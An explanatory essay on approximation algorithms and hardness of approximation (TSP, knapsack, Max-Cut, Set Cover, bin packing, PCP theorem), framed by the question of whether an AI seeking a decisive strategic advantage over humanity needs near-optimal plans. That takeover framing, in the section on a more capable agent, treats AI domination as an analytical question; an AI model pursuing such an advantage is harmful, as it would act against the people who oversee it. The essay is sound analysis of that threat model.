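# Near-Optimal and Good-Enough Solutions to Hard Problems, and Whether They Suffice for Decisive Advantage

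## What does it mean to settle for a good-enough solution?

An optimization problem is the task of finding the best option among many, by some stated measure. Airlines face such problems when they assign crews to flights, as do chip designers when they lay out components. For a large share of these problems, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer, and most computer scientists suspect none exists. People and software therefore use answers that are close to the best, or just good enough for the purpose. This matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence. If neither people nor AI can find the best plans, a very capable AI system might gain less from its ability than one would expect, but it also might not need the best plans.

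The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route for a delivery van that leaves a depot, visits every address on any given list once and returns. One particular list, with the distances between the addresses, is an *instance* of the problem. Any order that visits every address once is an allowed solution. The *objective* is the quantity to minimize, here the total distance, and the *optimum* is the smallest total distance of any allowed solution.

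A driver can visit 10 addresses in 3,628,800 possible orders, and 15 addresses in about 1.3 trillion. An essay on everyday planning, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, uses counts like these to explain why navigation apps fall back on approximate routes as the number of stops grows. But a large count doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A shelf of 200 books has far more possible orders than a 15-stop route, yet a computer can alphabetize the books almost instantly because sorting has a shortcut. Hard problems are those for which nobody has found a shortcut that works every time.

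### P, NP and NP-hardness

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route of at most 105 km?" is in NP because anyone given such a route can check its length by adding up its legs.

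The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* uses student housing to illustrate the difference between checking a solution and finding one. A university has 400 applicants, 100 dormitory places and a list of incompatible pairs who may not both get in. Checking a proposed list of 100 students is easy, but finding one by trying every combination is hopeless because there are more combinations than atoms in the known universe. In 1971, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently posed the P versus NP problem, which is whether every question with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them.

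A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Researchers prove this with reductions, which quickly translate any instance of one problem into an instance of another whose answer gives the answer to the original. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. This problem, coloring a map with three colors, planning a salesman's tour and tens of thousands of others all reduce to each other, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

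Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, and checking that a route is the shortest is hard too. A driver can confirm that a route is 105 km long by adding up the legs, but nobody knows a quick method that works on every instance for confirming that no route is shorter.

As of early December 2026, P versus NP is still open. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP. They also quote the theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in late November that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. Fortnow, however, does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

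Proving whether P equals NP would settle less about practice than people tend to assume. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, and even if P differs from NP, Fortnow thinks existing solvers could still work well on the instances people care about. NP-hardness describes a whole family of instances, including the hardest, so it doesn't make any particular delivery route difficult to plan. A laptop can find the exact optimum for 15 stops.

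NP-hard also does not mean "takes exponential time", although popular accounts often treat the two as the same. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a precise version of this belief for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from three-variable clauses. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so the running time is not strictly exponential, though it is still far above any polynomial. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version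 of the algorithm will ever beat the search method used in today's practical SAT solvers.

In the same post he asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. It's a good question, but answering it takes measurement, not just opinion, because the difference in value between the solutions people have and the best possible ones varies from problem to problem.

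### Giving up exactness

In *The Whats and Whys of Approximation Algorithms*, David Williamson and David Shmoys explain that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem can find optimal solutions in polynomial time for every instance, so anyone solving such a problem must give up optimality, speed or generality. A dispatcher with a free weekend can give up speed and let an exact solver run. One whose addresses all lie along a single road can give up generality and use a method made for that case. Most people give up optimality, in ways that are easy to confuse.

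An *approximation algorithm* runs in polynomial time and has a proven limit on how bad its answer can be. For example, the Christofides–Serdyukov algorithm always returns a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Generating information-dense promoter sequences with optimal string packing*, a 2024 paper on DNA design, mentions this result. The factor 1.5 is the algorithm's *approximation ratio*. If the shortest tour is 102 km, the algorithm will never return one longer than 153 km.

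A *heuristic* has no such proof. The obvious one for the van is to keep driving to the nearest unvisited address. Computing the route takes time proportional to the square of the number of stops, and the results often look sensible. But the rule can keep skipping an outlying address until reaching it requires a long trip back, and the DNA-design paper warns that its routes can be significantly longer than the optimum. The lecture notes *Approximation Algorithms* distinguish approximation algorithms from heuristics by whether they have a guarantee. Because the guarantee describes the worst possible instance, a good heuristic may well find a shorter route on a particular one.

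*Satisficing* is a rule for when to stop looking. If the van has to be back by five o'clock, a dispatcher who satisfices takes the first route they find that meets the deadline, whether it came from a heuristic, an approximation algorithm or the driver's memory.

The idea comes from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know their alternatives, can rank all the outcomes and calculate which choice is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do, or even can, perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He argued that limits on computing capacity should count among the constraints of the problem, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. Economists now call this approach *bounded rationality*.

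Simon's replacement begins by simplifying the payoff. A person selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory. Simon called the dividing line the *aspiration level*, a term he borrowed from psychology. This scheme treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though $25,000 is plainly better and a rational seller might be expected to care about the difference. Simon defends it partly on the grounds that offers tend to arrive one at a time. The seller must accept or refuse today's offer without seeing tomorrow's, and taking the first satisfactory one is then a well-defined policy.

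In an appendix, Simon shows that the lowest price a seller should accept today equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today and choosing well from then on. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On day three the seller has to take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on day two the seller should refuse anything lower than that. A seller who follows this rule can expect an average of $16,250 at the start of day two, so $16,250 is the threshold for day one.

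The calculation is short, but it needs the full probability distribution of future offers, which real sellers don't have. Simon's seller starts with a high asking price and adjusts it as offers come in. More generally, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which makes it likely that the search will find an acceptable option. A persistent searcher may instead keep the level fixed and look for new kinds of options.

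Simon anticipated the objection that satisficing is only optimization that accounts for the time and effort of searching. He answered that an agent could work out the optimal amount of persistence if it knew how much time and effort searching would take, but that it usually does not know. In a second paper, from 1956, he introduced the word "satisfice" for what organisms do instead of optimizing, and argued that their environments have structure that lets simple choice rules work well enough.

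Settling for a good move instead of the best one can vastly reduce how much a chess player has to search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of ranking every position, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

A hard problem can stay hard even when a good-enough solution will do. An aspiration level turns "find the shortest route" into "find a route under 120 km", and the difficulty of the new task depends on the number chosen. If the shortest route is 102 km, meeting a target of 120 km may take seconds, but meeting a target of 102 km means solving the original problem. Settling for "good enough" therefore avoids NP-hardness only when the standard leaves some slack, so the deadline, budget or competitor that sets the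 standard matters as much as the solver's skill.

### Bounds and headroom

To judge how much slack there is, one needs to know roughly where the optimum lies, and often nobody does. But people can usually find a *bound*, a proven limit on how good any solution can be. The van, for example, arrives at every stop by one leg and leaves by another, and together those two legs are at least as long as the two shortest connections from that stop. We can add up the two shortest connections for every stop, including the depot, and halve the total because each leg joins two stops. No round trip can be shorter than the result.

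That argument doesn't require the legs to join into a single loop. Dropping such a requirement produces a *relaxation*, an easier problem whose optimum is at least as good as the original's. Solvers use more elaborate relaxations to get tighter bounds.

Suppose such a calculation proves that no route is shorter than 100 km, and the best route an experienced dispatcher has found is 110 km. The true optimum, which neither the dispatcher nor the software knows yet, is 102 km. The *headroom* is the largest improvement still possible over the best human solution. Here it is 8 km out of 110, about 7.3%. Someone who knows only the bound cannot compute that figure but can still say that the headroom is at most 10 km out of 110, about 9.1%. This second number is the *optimality gap*, the percentage difference between the solution in hand and the best proven bound. (Some authors divide by the bound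 instead, which would make it 10%.)

The 2 km between the bound and the optimum reflect weakness in the proof, so no route can eliminate them. Someone who doesn't know the optimum can't distinguish them from room for improvement. A large gap between a route's length and the bound may therefore mean a poor route or a poor bound. A small gap is much more informative because it shows that little improvement is possible.

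The bound applies even to machines far more intelligent than people, because it is a theorem about the routes themselves and does not depend on who searches, for how long or on what hardware. A superhuman planner might find the 102 km route in a millisecond where the dispatcher would need a month, but it cannot find a 99 km route, because none exists. A proof that P = NP would not change the bound either, since NP-hardness concerns the effort needed to find good solutions and the bound holds even with unlimited effort.

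The cap applies only to the instance as stated. A clever planner may rent a second van, move the depot or persuade a customer to collect a parcel in person. Each of these changes creates a new instance with its own optimum, so the old bound no longer applies. Anyone who claims that AI has little left to gain from a task therefore has to specify which features of the task are fixed.

### The question for a more capable agent

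In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. This is a threshold, like the dispatcher's deadline. Whether an agent crosses it depends on what its rivals can do, and the optimum matters only indirectly, by limiting how good anyone's plan can be.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* treats computational hardness as a lasting limit even on superhuman minds, while Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that hardness doesn't imply AI must be weak. They disagree about whether, if exact optimization is out of reach for everyone, that limits what a more capable agent can gain over a less capable one. Would an AI system seeking a decisive advantage over humanity need near-optimal plans, or only plans good enough to win?

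## Which hard problems can be solved almost perfectly with a guarantee?

A fast exact algorithm for the traveling salesman problem would give fast exact algorithms for every other problem in NP. Near-optimal algorithms don't transfer this way, because a reduction, which translates one problem into another, can turn a solution 1% away from the optimum of one problem into a solution 50% away from the optimum of the other. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of planning a mail round that must cover certain streets. Exact solutions to this problem and to the traveling salesman problem can be translated into each other, but the standard reductions don't preserve approximation ratios. NP-hard problems therefore differ widely in how close a fast algorithm can get to the optimum on every instance. For some, it can get as close as the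 user wants if given enough extra computing time, while for others the best possible guarantee gets worse as the instance grows.

### Any accuracy, at a price

In the *knapsack problem*, a courier whose bag holds 10 kg has to choose the parcels that earn the highest total fee. *Dynamic programming* solves this exactly by building the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. A computer keeps a table that lists, for every possible total fee, the lightest set of parcels that earns exactly that amount. It updates the table one parcel at a time. The lightest set earning $600 either leaves out the new parcel or combines it with the lightest set of earlier parcels that earns the rest. After the last parcel, the optimum is the highest fee whose lightest set fits in the bag.

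However, adding one digit to every fee barely lengthens the input but makes the table ten times as long, so the method doesn't run in polynomial time. Knapsack is NP-hard.

Rounding the fees shortens the table. Suppose the fees for four parcels are $400 (7 kg), $309 (5 kg), $295 (5 kg) and $200 (3 kg). Dividing by ten and dropping the remainders gives 40, 30, 29 and 20, so the table needs 120 entries instead of 1,205. By rounded fees, the best load is the $400 and $200 parcels, which total 60, compared with 59 for the two middle parcels. That load earns $600, while the true optimum, the two middle parcels, earns $604.

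Rounding takes less than $10 off each parcel's fee, so the chosen load falls less than $40 short of the best one. The best load earns at least as much as the highest single fee, because the courier could carry that parcel alone. Since $40 is 10% of that fee, the loss is less than 10% of the best possible total.

For *n* parcels and a permitted error of ε, the algorithm divides each fee by ε/*n* times the highest fee and rounds the result. Each rounded fee is at most *n*/ε, so the table has about *n*²/ε entries, and updating it for every parcel takes about *n*³/ε steps. With 100 parcels, an error of 1% takes about 100 million steps and an error of 0.1% takes about a billion. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published the first method of this kind in 1975.

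An *approximation scheme* is an algorithm that accepts any ε above zero and finds a solution within that fraction of the optimum, in polynomial time for each fixed ε. The scheme for knapsack is particularly good because its running time grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

The traveling salesman problem also has an approximation scheme when the stops are points in the plane and distances are measured in straight lines. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently discovered such schemes in 1996. Arora's algorithm encloses the stops in a square and keeps dividing squares into quarters until none holds more than one stop. It shifts this grid by a random amount and lets the route cross the sides of squares only at evenly spaced points called portals. Starting with the smallest squares, it records the shortest way to visit the stops inside each square for every pattern of portals the route could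 use. It then combines the results for four neighboring squares into results for the larger square that contains them.

Making the route pass through portals adds little to its length. Portals on the sides of large squares are far apart, so crossing such a side can require a long detour, but a randomly shifted grid seldom puts one across any given leg. Each time the squares halve in size, a leg becomes twice as likely to cross a side of that size and the detour becomes half as long. The two effects cancel, so every size of square adds the same expected detour. With about log *n* sizes and *m* portals per side, the detours add roughly (log *n*)/*m* of the route's length. Choosing *m* = (log *n*)/ε reduces that fraction to about ε.

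Mitchell's scheme also cuts the plane into pieces and uses dynamic programming. He proved that any route can be lengthened slightly so that it can be divided repeatedly by straight cuts that each cross only a few legs.

High accuracy takes a lot of computation in both schemes. The simple version of Arora's algorithm has about *n*^O(1/ε) portal patterns, which is polynomial for each fixed ε, but an error of 1% gives an exponent in the hundreds. Arora later reduced the running time to *n*(log *n*)^O(1/ε), which is still too slow for dispatchers to use.

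### Traveling salesman without a map

A grid doesn't help if the "distances" are driving times or fares. The Christofides–Serdyukov algorithm, which Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov found independently in the 1970s, still guarantees a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest one, as long as detours are never shorter than direct routes (the *triangle inequality*). The algorithm's steps show why its tour can't exceed 153 km when the shortest is 102 km.

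1. The algorithm finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of legs that connects all the stops. This is easy to compute. It is at most 102 km long, because removing one leg from the shortest tour leaves a set of legs that still connects everything.
2. A round trip needs an even number of legs at every stop, since the driver leaves as often as they arrive. Some stops in the tree have an odd number. There are always an even number of these odd stops, so the algorithm can match them in pairs, and it adds the shortest set of legs that does so.
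3. Every stop now has an even number of legs, and a driver can travel along each leg exactly once and finish at the start. The algorithm follows this walk but skips any stop that it has already visited. By the triangle inequality, skipping never adds distance.

The legs added in step 2 total at most 51 km. Skipping every stop on the shortest tour except the odd ones leaves a loop of at most 102 km. Coloring the loop's legs alternately red and blue gives two ways of pairing the odd stops, and the shorter is at most half the loop, or 51 km. The final tour is therefore at most 102 + 51 = 153 km.

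For more than forty years, nobody beat 3/2 for general metrics. Then Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan proved a ratio of 3/2 − ε, where ε is a constant above 10⁻³⁶. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reports that a later analysis by Gurvits, Klein and Leake raised ε to about 10⁻³⁴. On the 102 km route, an ε of that size lowers the guaranteed maximum by about 10⁻²⁹ meters, far less than the width of a proton.

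The new algorithm replaces the shortest tree with a random one. It starts from a relaxation that lets a tour use fractions of legs, then draws a spanning tree that includes each leg with a probability about equal to its fraction and is otherwise as random as possible. On average, the tree is no longer than the relaxation's fractional tour, and its randomness means that repairing the odd stops adds very slightly less than half the tour's length. Li and colleagues adapted the method to mail rounds, again with a gain of just over 10⁻³⁶.

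Gupta and colleagues made a larger advance on networks where every link has length 1. Their ratio of 89/64, about 1.391, is the first improvement on 7/5 in 14 years. For general metrics, the known hardness proofs rule out only ratios below 123/122, so the best guarantee a fast algorithm can give is somewhere between 0.8% and 50% above the optimum.

### Max-Cut and the number 0.878

The *Max-Cut* problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin for each node cuts half the links on average. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that guarantees about 87.8% of the optimum. (Ratios for maximization problems are below 1.)

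They label each node *i* with a number *xᵢ* that is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. For a link between *i* and *j*, the expression (1 − *xᵢxⱼ*)/2 is 1 if the two nodes are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group, so the problem is to maximize the sum of this expression over all links.

Goemans and Williamson relax the problem by replacing each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in *n*-dimensional space. A link between two arrows at an angle θ contributes (1 − cos θ)/2. *Semidefinite programming*, a method for optimizing over such arrows, finds the best arrangement to any desired precision in polynomial time. The original numbers correspond to arrows that all lie along one line, so the relaxed optimum is at least as large as the true one.

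The algorithm turns the arrows back into two groups by slicing space with a random *hyperplane* (a flat surface) through the origin and grouping the nodes by which side their arrows fall on. In the plane containing two arrows, the hyperplane appears as a line with a random direction, so it separates them with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. For example, it separates arrows at right angles half the time and opposite arrows every time.

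For each link, the chance of a cut divided by the link's contribution to the relaxation is

2θ / (π(1 − cos θ)).

This ratio is 1 at 90° and at 180°, and its minimum is about 0.8786, near 133.6°. At that angle the link contributes 0.845 to the relaxation and the slice cuts it with probability 0.742. Since the slice cuts every link with probability at least 0.878 times its contribution, the average cut contains at least 0.878 times the relaxed optimum, and therefore at least 0.878 times the true one.

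In a triangle of three linked nodes, for example, the best arrows point 120° apart. Each link then contributes 0.75, so the relaxed optimum is 2.25. Any random line cuts two of the three links. No cut can exceed the relaxed optimum, and a cut contains a whole number of links, so two is the best possible.

OpenAI proved in 2026 that beating the Goemans–Williamson constant on every network is NP-hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists the family of papers containing that proof as formalized in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check.

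### A factor of two, and a factor that grows

A city that wants a camera at at least one end of every street, using as few cameras as possible, faces the *Vertex Cover* problem. A simple algorithm picks any street with no camera at either end, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every street is covered. The streets it picks share no junctions, so any solution needs at least one camera for each of them. The algorithm uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

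Always choosing the junction with the most uncovered streets has no constant-factor guarantee, although it seems less wasteful than putting cameras at both ends of a street. On some large networks it does much worse than a factor of two. The same family of OpenAI papers contains a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

*Set Cover* is more general. For example, a health service has a list of possible clinic sites, each within reach of certain villages, and wants the fewest sites that together serve every village. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the site that reaches the most unserved villages.

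Suppose the optimum is *k* sites and *r* villages are still unserved. Those *k* sites could serve all *r* villages, so at least one of them reaches *r*/*k* or more. Each greedy choice therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/*k*)*r* villages unserved. If there were *n* villages at the start, fewer than *n* · e^(−ln *n*) = 1 remain after *k* ln *n* choices, rounded up, which means none remain. The greedy algorithm uses at most about ln *n* times the optimal number of sites, a factor of 6.9 for a thousand villages and 13.8 for a million.

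Greedy choices can go wrong in this way. Suppose 14 villages lie in two rows of seven, and each row has a site that could serve all of it. Three other sites serve blocks of eight, four and two villages, each split evenly between the rows. The greedy algorithm takes the block of eight first because a row has only seven. That leaves three villages in each row, so it takes the block of four and then the block of two. It opens three clinics where two would do. Larger versions of this layout make the ratio arbitrarily large. According to *An improved approximation algorithm for k-Median* (2025), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln *n*, for any constant ε above zero, unless P = NP.

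### Guarantees that moved in October 2026

OpenAI's October 2026 release also changed what researchers know about bin packing, k-median and shortest superstrings. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean formalizations of many of the proofs but did not list them. According to the repository's notes, quoted in the catalogue, "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Other researchers have since built on the bin packing and k-median results, and none of their papers discussed below reports a correction or withdrawal.

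*Bin packing* is the problem of fitting a list of items into as few boxes of capacity 1 as possible. *Online Bin Packing with Per-Bin Maximum Delay* (2026) includes a short argument that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 between the number of boxes it uses and the fewest possible. Items with a total size of exactly 2 fit into two boxes only if they can be split into two groups of equal size, and deciding whether they can is NP-hard. An algorithm with a ratio below 3/2 would use two boxes whenever two suffice, so it would solve the splitting problem.

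That argument applies only when the optimum is tiny. Doron-Arad (2026) reports in *Additive Ω(log* OPT) Gap for Bin Packing with Three Items per Bin* that the best known algorithm uses at most OPT + O(log OPT) boxes, where OPT is the fewest boxes possible. For large shipments, the excess is a negligible percentage. Even First Fit Decreasing, which takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first box with room, never needs more than 11/9 OPT + 2/3 boxes.

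OpenAI proved that guaranteeing OPT plus any constant number of boxes is NP-hard. Its construction also refuted a long-standing conjecture that the optimum never exceeds the standard relaxation, rounded up, by more than one box. Doron-Arad strengthened the hardness result by showing that the excess must grow at least in proportion to log* OPT, even when every item takes up about a third of a box. The function log* counts how many times you must take the base-2 logarithm of a number to bring it down to 1 or less. It is 4 for 65,536 and only 5 for 10⁸⁰, so this limit has little practical effect on packing.

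The *k-median* problem is to open *k* warehouses so as to minimize the total distance from customers to their nearest warehouse. *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the guarantee from 6⅔ times the minimum down to just above 2. In October 2026 Byrka, Guo and colleagues reached 1.9999, and another team reached 1.95. The same month OpenAI's model reached 1 + 2/*e* + ε, about 1.736, for any ε above zero. Researchers had known since 2002 that going below 1 + 2/*e* is NP-hard, so the guarantee is now essentially as good as it can be.

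A simplified case shows where 1 + 2/*e* comes from. The relaxation lets warehouses be partly open, and each customer uses fractions that add up to one whole warehouse. Suppose all of a customer's fractional warehouses are equally far away. A suitable random rounding opens at least one of them with probability about 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%. Otherwise the customer must use a substitute about three times as far away. The expected distance is then (1 − 1/*e*) + 3/*e* = 1 + 2/*e* times the original.

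*Metric Facility Location at the Approximation Threshold* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdian and Mirrokni, 2026) reproves from scratch the key inequality behind OpenAI's result, which is good evidence that the inequality is right. The paper applies it to a related problem in which any number of warehouses may open but each has an opening cost. Its rounding keeps opening costs at the relaxation's level on average and multiplies connection costs by about 1 + 2/*e*. Opening more warehouses raises opening costs and lowers connection costs. With a tuning parameter *s*, the opening factor becomes 1 + ln *s* and the connection factor becomes 1 + 2/(*es*). The two are equal at α ≈ 1.463, the solution of α = 1 + 2*e*^(−α). Guha and Khuller had found the same number in the 1990s as the limit for polynomial-time algorithms, so this guarantee also matches the known limit.

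The *shortest common superstring* problem is to find the shortest string that contains every string in a given set. It arises in data compression and in assembling genomes from overlapping fragments. *The Greedy Superstring Conjecture Is False* (Chukhin, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published approximation ratio was 2.466 when OpenAI announced an algorithm with a ratio of 2. The paper also gives a separate algorithm with a ratio of 7/3.

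### What a guarantee is worth

The shortest superstring problem also shows that a guarantee can be a poor guide to ordinary performance. The greedy algorithm repeatedly merges the two strings with the longest overlap. Given abbbb, bbbbb and bbbba, it may join the first and last into abbbba, which doesn't overlap with bbbbb. The result has 11 letters, while the optimum, abbbbba, has 7. With longer strings of the same pattern, the greedy result approaches twice the optimal length, and for almost forty years researchers conjectured that it never exceeds that.

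Chukhin and colleagues, whose first proofs came from AI models, refuted that conjecture. They constructed instances on which the greedy result approaches 2.4 times the optimum, and proved that it never exceeds 3 times. They also note that the algorithm is known to work well in practice. The bad instances consist of binary strings with four or five ones, separated by runs of zeros whose lengths were chosen to provoke the wrong merges, and real data rarely contains such patterns. *The Greedy Superstring Algorithm Achieves Ratio 2 for Strings of Length 6* (2026) adds that the greedy method is simpler and faster than the known algorithms with better ratios.

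Results are usually much better than the guarantee. Many of these methods start by solving a relaxation, which gives a bound on the optimum for that particular instance, and this bound often shows how good the result is. In one network that Gupta and colleagues work through, the relaxation proves that no tour is shorter than 26, and their method yields a tour of at most 27, which is therefore within 4% of the optimum. Their general theorem guarantees only a tour of at most 36.

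A better approximation ratio doesn't necessarily make an algorithm more useful. Arora's scheme has a far stronger guarantee in the plane than Christofides's algorithm, but it is much too slow at high accuracy. An improvement of 10⁻³⁴ in the ratio is too small to matter when routing any fleet. A worst-case guarantee matters most when an opponent chooses the instance, because an opponent who knows the planner's heuristic can search for inputs on which it fails.

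## Which problems resist even a rough approximation?

Unless P = NP, the ln *n* limit for Set Cover applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, including those not yet invented, so it limits AI systems as much as people. Showing that a problem is NP-hard to solve exactly is not enough to prove such a limit.

NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out a good approximation, as Max-3SAT shows. The task is to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible, where each clause joins three variables with "or", as in "*x* or not *y* or *z*". Because 3-SAT is NP-hard, a fast algorithm can't always distinguish a formula whose clauses can all be true together from one in which at least one clause must fail. But an algorithm that only has to get within 1% of the optimum doesn't need to tell them apart, because satisfying 995 of 1,000 clauses meets that target in either case.

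### Gap reductions and the PCP theorem

Researchers rule out approximation with a *gap reduction*, which translates the yes-instances and no-instances of a hard question into optimization instances such that the optima for yes-instances lie far from those for no-instances. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for minimization problems. If every yes-instance becomes an instance with an optimum of at most *A*, and every no-instance becomes one with an optimum of at least *B*, then guaranteeing any approximation ratio below *B*/*A* is as hard as answering the original question.

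For example, let *A* be 100 km and *B* be 150 km. An algorithm with a ratio of 1.4 returns a route of at most 140 km whenever the answer is yes. When the answer is no, every route is at least 150 km long, so the length of the returned route is enough to determine the answer.

The hard part is creating the gap. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Shmuel Safra, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy did this in 1992 with the *PCP theorem*. They proved that there is a constant ρ above zero and a polynomial-time translation from any 3-SAT formula to a new one, such that:

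- if some assignment satisfies the original formula, some assignment satisfies every clause of the new one;
- if no assignment satisfies the original formula, every assignment violates at least a fraction ρ of the new clauses.

Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 1% and someone has a fast algorithm that always satisfies more than 99% as many clauses as the best assignment. They could then use it to solve 3-SAT as follows.

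1. Translate the original formula into the new one.
2. Run the algorithm on the new formula and count the clauses it satisfies.
3. If the count is more than 99% of the clauses, answer "satisfiable". Otherwise, answer "unsatisfiable".

This always gives the right answer. If the original formula is satisfiable, the best assignment satisfies all the new clauses, so the algorithm satisfies more than 99% of them. If it is unsatisfiable, no assignment satisfies more than 99% of them. The approximation algorithm would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which exists only if P = NP.

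PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". An assignment for the new formula works as a proof that the original formula is satisfiable, and a checker can test it by picking clauses at random and reading three bits for each. A correct proof always passes. If the original formula is unsatisfiable and ρ is 1%, any supposed proof violates at least 1% of the clauses. A checker that tests 300 random clauses will then reject it with a probability of about 95%, reading at most 900 bits however long the proof is.

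An ordinary proof may contain a mistake in only one line, so the translation has to spread any mistake over the whole text. Irit Dinur's 2007 proof of the theorem does this gradually, starting with a formula in which perhaps only one clause in a million must fail. Each round roughly doubles that fraction and makes the formula larger by a constant factor. Fewer than 20 doublings raise one in a million to a constant. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the original formula's size, so the final formula is still polynomial in length.

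### When a coin toss is the best guarantee

The PCP theorem shows that some approximation ratio for Max-3SAT is NP-hard to guarantee, but not which one. Johan Håstad found the exact threshold in the late 1990s. If you set every variable by tossing a coin, a clause with three different variables fails only when all three tosses go the wrong way, which happens one time in eight, so 7/8 of such clauses are satisfied on average. Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

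Håstad's argument starts with equations such as "*x* + *y* + *z* is even", where each variable is 0 or 1. Random values satisfy half of them on average. He showed that for any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 1/2 + ε.

Each equation translates into four clauses, one to exclude each of the four settings of its three variables that violate it. An assignment that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and one that violates it fails exactly one. In the first kind of system, some assignment therefore satisfies nearly all the clauses. In the second, every assignment violates almost half the equations and fails one of the four clauses for each, so at most just over 7/8 of all clauses can be satisfied. With more work, Håstad obtained the same 7/8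 threshold for formulas that are fully satisfiable.

This means that no fast algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee for Max-3SAT than one that never looks at the formula.

For Set Cover, Uriel Feige proved the ln *n* threshold in the 1990s under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Dinur and David Steurer later proved it from P ≠ NP alone.

*Clique*, the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another, is much harder to approximate. You can turn a 3-SAT formula into such a network by making one node for each of the seven ways to satisfy each clause, and linking two nodes from different clauses when they agree on every variable they share. Any clique then describes a consistent partial assignment, so the largest clique has as many nodes as the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. A 10% gap in the number of satisfiable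 clauses therefore becomes a 10% gap in the size of the largest clique.

Repetition widens the gap. Consider a larger network whose nodes are lists of seven old nodes, with two lists linked if their entries at every position are either the same or linked. The size of its largest clique is the seventh power of the original's, so a ratio of 0.9 becomes 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. With long enough lists, the ratio falls below any positive constant.

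Håstad, and later David Zuckerman under the weaker assumption P ≠ NP, strengthened this almost as far as possible. For any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network containing a clique of *n*^(1−ε) people from one whose largest clique has at most *n*^ε. With ε = 0.1 and a million people, those cliques have about 250,000 and 4 members. Any one person is already a clique of size 1, and no fast algorithm guarantees much more.

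### The Unique Games Conjecture

For some other problems, these methods left a gap between what the best known algorithms guarantee and what had been proved NP-hard. For Max-Cut, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm guarantees 0.878 of the optimum, but until 2026 researchers had shown NP-hardness only for ratios above 16/17, about 0.941. For Vertex Cover, the best algorithm guaranteed a factor of 2, but they had ruled out only factors below √2, about 1.414.

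In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close such ranges if true. It concerns networks in which every node needs a label from a fixed list and every link has a rule about the labels at its ends. In a *unique game*, the label at one end of a link determines the label required at the other. For example, the nodes could be events and the labels hours on a 12-hour clock, with rules such as "the ferry leaves five hours after the market opens".

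A timetable that obeys every rule is easy to find if one exists. Once you guess the hour of one event, the rules fix the hours of all the events connected to it, one link at a time, so each connected part of the network needs at most twelve guesses. But if the best timetable breaks even 1% of the rules, a chain of deductions may pass through a broken rule, and every hour after that is wrong.

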